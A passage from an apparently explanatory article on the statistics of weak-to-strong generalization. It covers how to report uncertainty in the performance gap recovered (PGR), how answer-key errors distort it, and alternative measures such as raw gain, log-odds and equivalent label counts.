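A study should also say which population its error bars refer to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarizes a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set. The same distinction applies to PGR, and errors in the answer key affect PGR on both sets. For a claim about these 1,000 questions, the error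 bars need to cover only variation in training and in the models' answers. For a claim about questions of this kind, they also need to cover the choice of questions.

### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance became more specific in 2026, but it is mostly about single scores and comparisons between two models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft published by NIST, the US standards agency, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and sets out practices agreed by a network of nine countries and the European Union. These include reporting standard errors or intervals, choosing the number of items by power analysis where possible, and keeping full logs of the models' answers. The document has no advice on ratios whose denominator is uncertain.

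*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, recommends explaining any floors, ceilings and baselines, and stating which sources of uncertainty the error bars leave out. The author checklist in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) calls for stating whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and what variation it captures. It also warns against symmetric error bars for asymmetric distributions, which matters for PGR because its intervals become lopsided when the gap is small.

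NAAIMES also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down and approve their plans before testing a model. For a PGR study, the plan should include any rule for excluding tasks. The rule should use a gap measured on separate items, because excluding tasks by their gap on the test items tends to keep tasks whose gap is large by chance. A study could estimate each task's gap on half of the items, decide which tasks to keep, and calculate PGR on the other half.

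The same document suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. This is especially true for PGR. If a study keeps only 250 of its 1,000 items for the final test, the standard error of PGR is twice what it would be with all 1,000.

### What the report would look like

A full report of the worked example's result would fit in a small table. The intervals are Fieller intervals that treat the items as independent. They account only for uncertainty from the choice of items, because the example has one training run per model.

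| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, student, ceiling model | 85.0%, 88.0%, 90.0% of 1,000 items |
| Student's improvement | 3.0 points (standard error 1.2) |
| Gap | 5.0 points (standard error 1.3) |
| PGR, original key | 0.60 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.96) |
| Audit | 200 disagreement items re-labelled, 20 keys changed |
| PGR, corrected key | 1.00 (95% interval 0.66 to 1.54) |

The corrected PGR lies outside the original interval, which accounted for random variation in the choice of questions but not for systematic errors in the key.

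Studies should also release each model's answer to each item, so that others can repeat the audit. If the data are private, a study that uses a two-option test need only report the six counts in the first table and the total number of items. From those seven numbers, a reader can calculate the improvement, the gap, the PGR and its standard error (assuming independent items), and how many wrong keys would change the conclusion.

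### Alternatives to PGR

Some of PGR's problems come from its denominator, so another measure might do better. The table compares several measures on the opening example, in which the weak supervisor, student and ceiling model answered 70%, 80% and 90% of two-way questions correctly. It also includes a strong model that answers 75% correctly after training on a small set of reference labels.

| Measure | Perfect key | 5% of keys wrong at random |
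|---|---|---|
| PGR | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raw gain | 10 points | 9 points |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Error rate of the strong model with few labels, divided by the student's | 1.25 | 1.20 |

The raw gain, S − W, can be calculated without a ceiling model and has no denominator that could approach zero. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, for numerical answers scored by squared error, the student's gain is at least as large as its misfit, the average squared difference between its predictions and its supervisor's. This lower bound can be computed without an answer key.

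The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Of all the functions the student can learn, training picks the one closest to the supervisor's. Suppose these functions form a convex set (a weighted average of any two is also in the set) and include the true function. Then the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. When the student can only approximate the truth and has limited data, the result still holds with some added error terms. In experiments on predicting molecular properties, the gains closely followed the misfits.

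The theorem doesn't cover classification. In the worked audit, the student and the supervisor disagree on 150 of 1,000 items. By the original key, the student is right on 90 of those items and the supervisor on 60, so the student gains only 30 marks. Raw gains also aren't on a common scale, as PGR scores are.

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, rise more per point of accuracy near 100%, where each point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. This makes them very sensitive to a flawed key. If a student improves from 98% to 99%, the log-odds gain is 0.70. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong at random, the observed scores are 93.2% and 94.1%, and the gain is only 0.15. Key errors still change PGR when it is computed from log-odds instead of accuracy. In the 70-80-90 example, it is 0.40 with a perfect key and 0.43 with the flawed one.

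The last row of the table is the outperforming ratio of Dong and colleagues, with error rates in place of excess risk. It shows whether a small set of reference labels is better used to train a weak supervisor or to train the strong model directly. If the ratio is below 1, training the strong model directly is more accurate and requires less training overall. Random errors in a two-option key pull the ratio towards 1 but can't move it past 1, so on average they don't change which approach comes out ahead. But the ratio depends heavily on how many labels the strong model gets. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, the student beat the directly trained model at moderate label counts but lost to it at higher ones.

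A related measure is the number of reference labels that would train the strong model to the student's score. Dong and colleagues derived formulas that give this number for their theoretical model when label noise causes most of the error. For example, the strong model might have 100 relevant features and the weak one 200, as in their simulations, with the weak supervisor trained on 400 reference labels and the student on 4,000 weak labels. If the models share only ten features, the student is as good as a strong model trained on about 1,450 reference labels. If they share 90, the equivalent is only about 320, so training the strong model on the original 400 would be better.

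This measure is easy to understand, and random errors in the test key don't change it on average, because models with equal scores would still have equal scores. However, it requires training the strong model on many different amounts of data. Scores also tend to level off as the data grow, so a small error in the student's score can become a large error in the number of labels. If the student beats every directly trained model, the study has no equivalent number to report. A rough figure can still be informative. In the production test of Internal Coherence Maximization described earlier, the method beat training on 512 human labels and lost to training on 5,000, so it was equivalent to somewhere between 512 and 5,000 labels.

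### When PGR is the better choice

PGR is useful because it allows comparisons between tasks and between pairs of models. Burns and colleagues listed as an advantage of their experiment that researchers can run it on any task and with any weak and strong model, and results from such different settings need a common scale. On chess puzzles, for example, they found that PGR fell as the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same, because the students' accuracy levelled off while the ceiling rose. Raw gains would have changed little, so readers could not have seen from them that weak supervision was drawing out a shrinking share of what the larger models could do.

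PGR and the raw gain rank methods on a single task in the same order, so PGR is worth the extra uncertainty only when a study covers several tasks or model sizes. Even then, the gaps must be well above zero, and the ceiling models must have learned from similar numbers of labels of similar quality. The errors in the answer key must also be close to random, few compared with the gap, or corrected by auditing the disagreement items.
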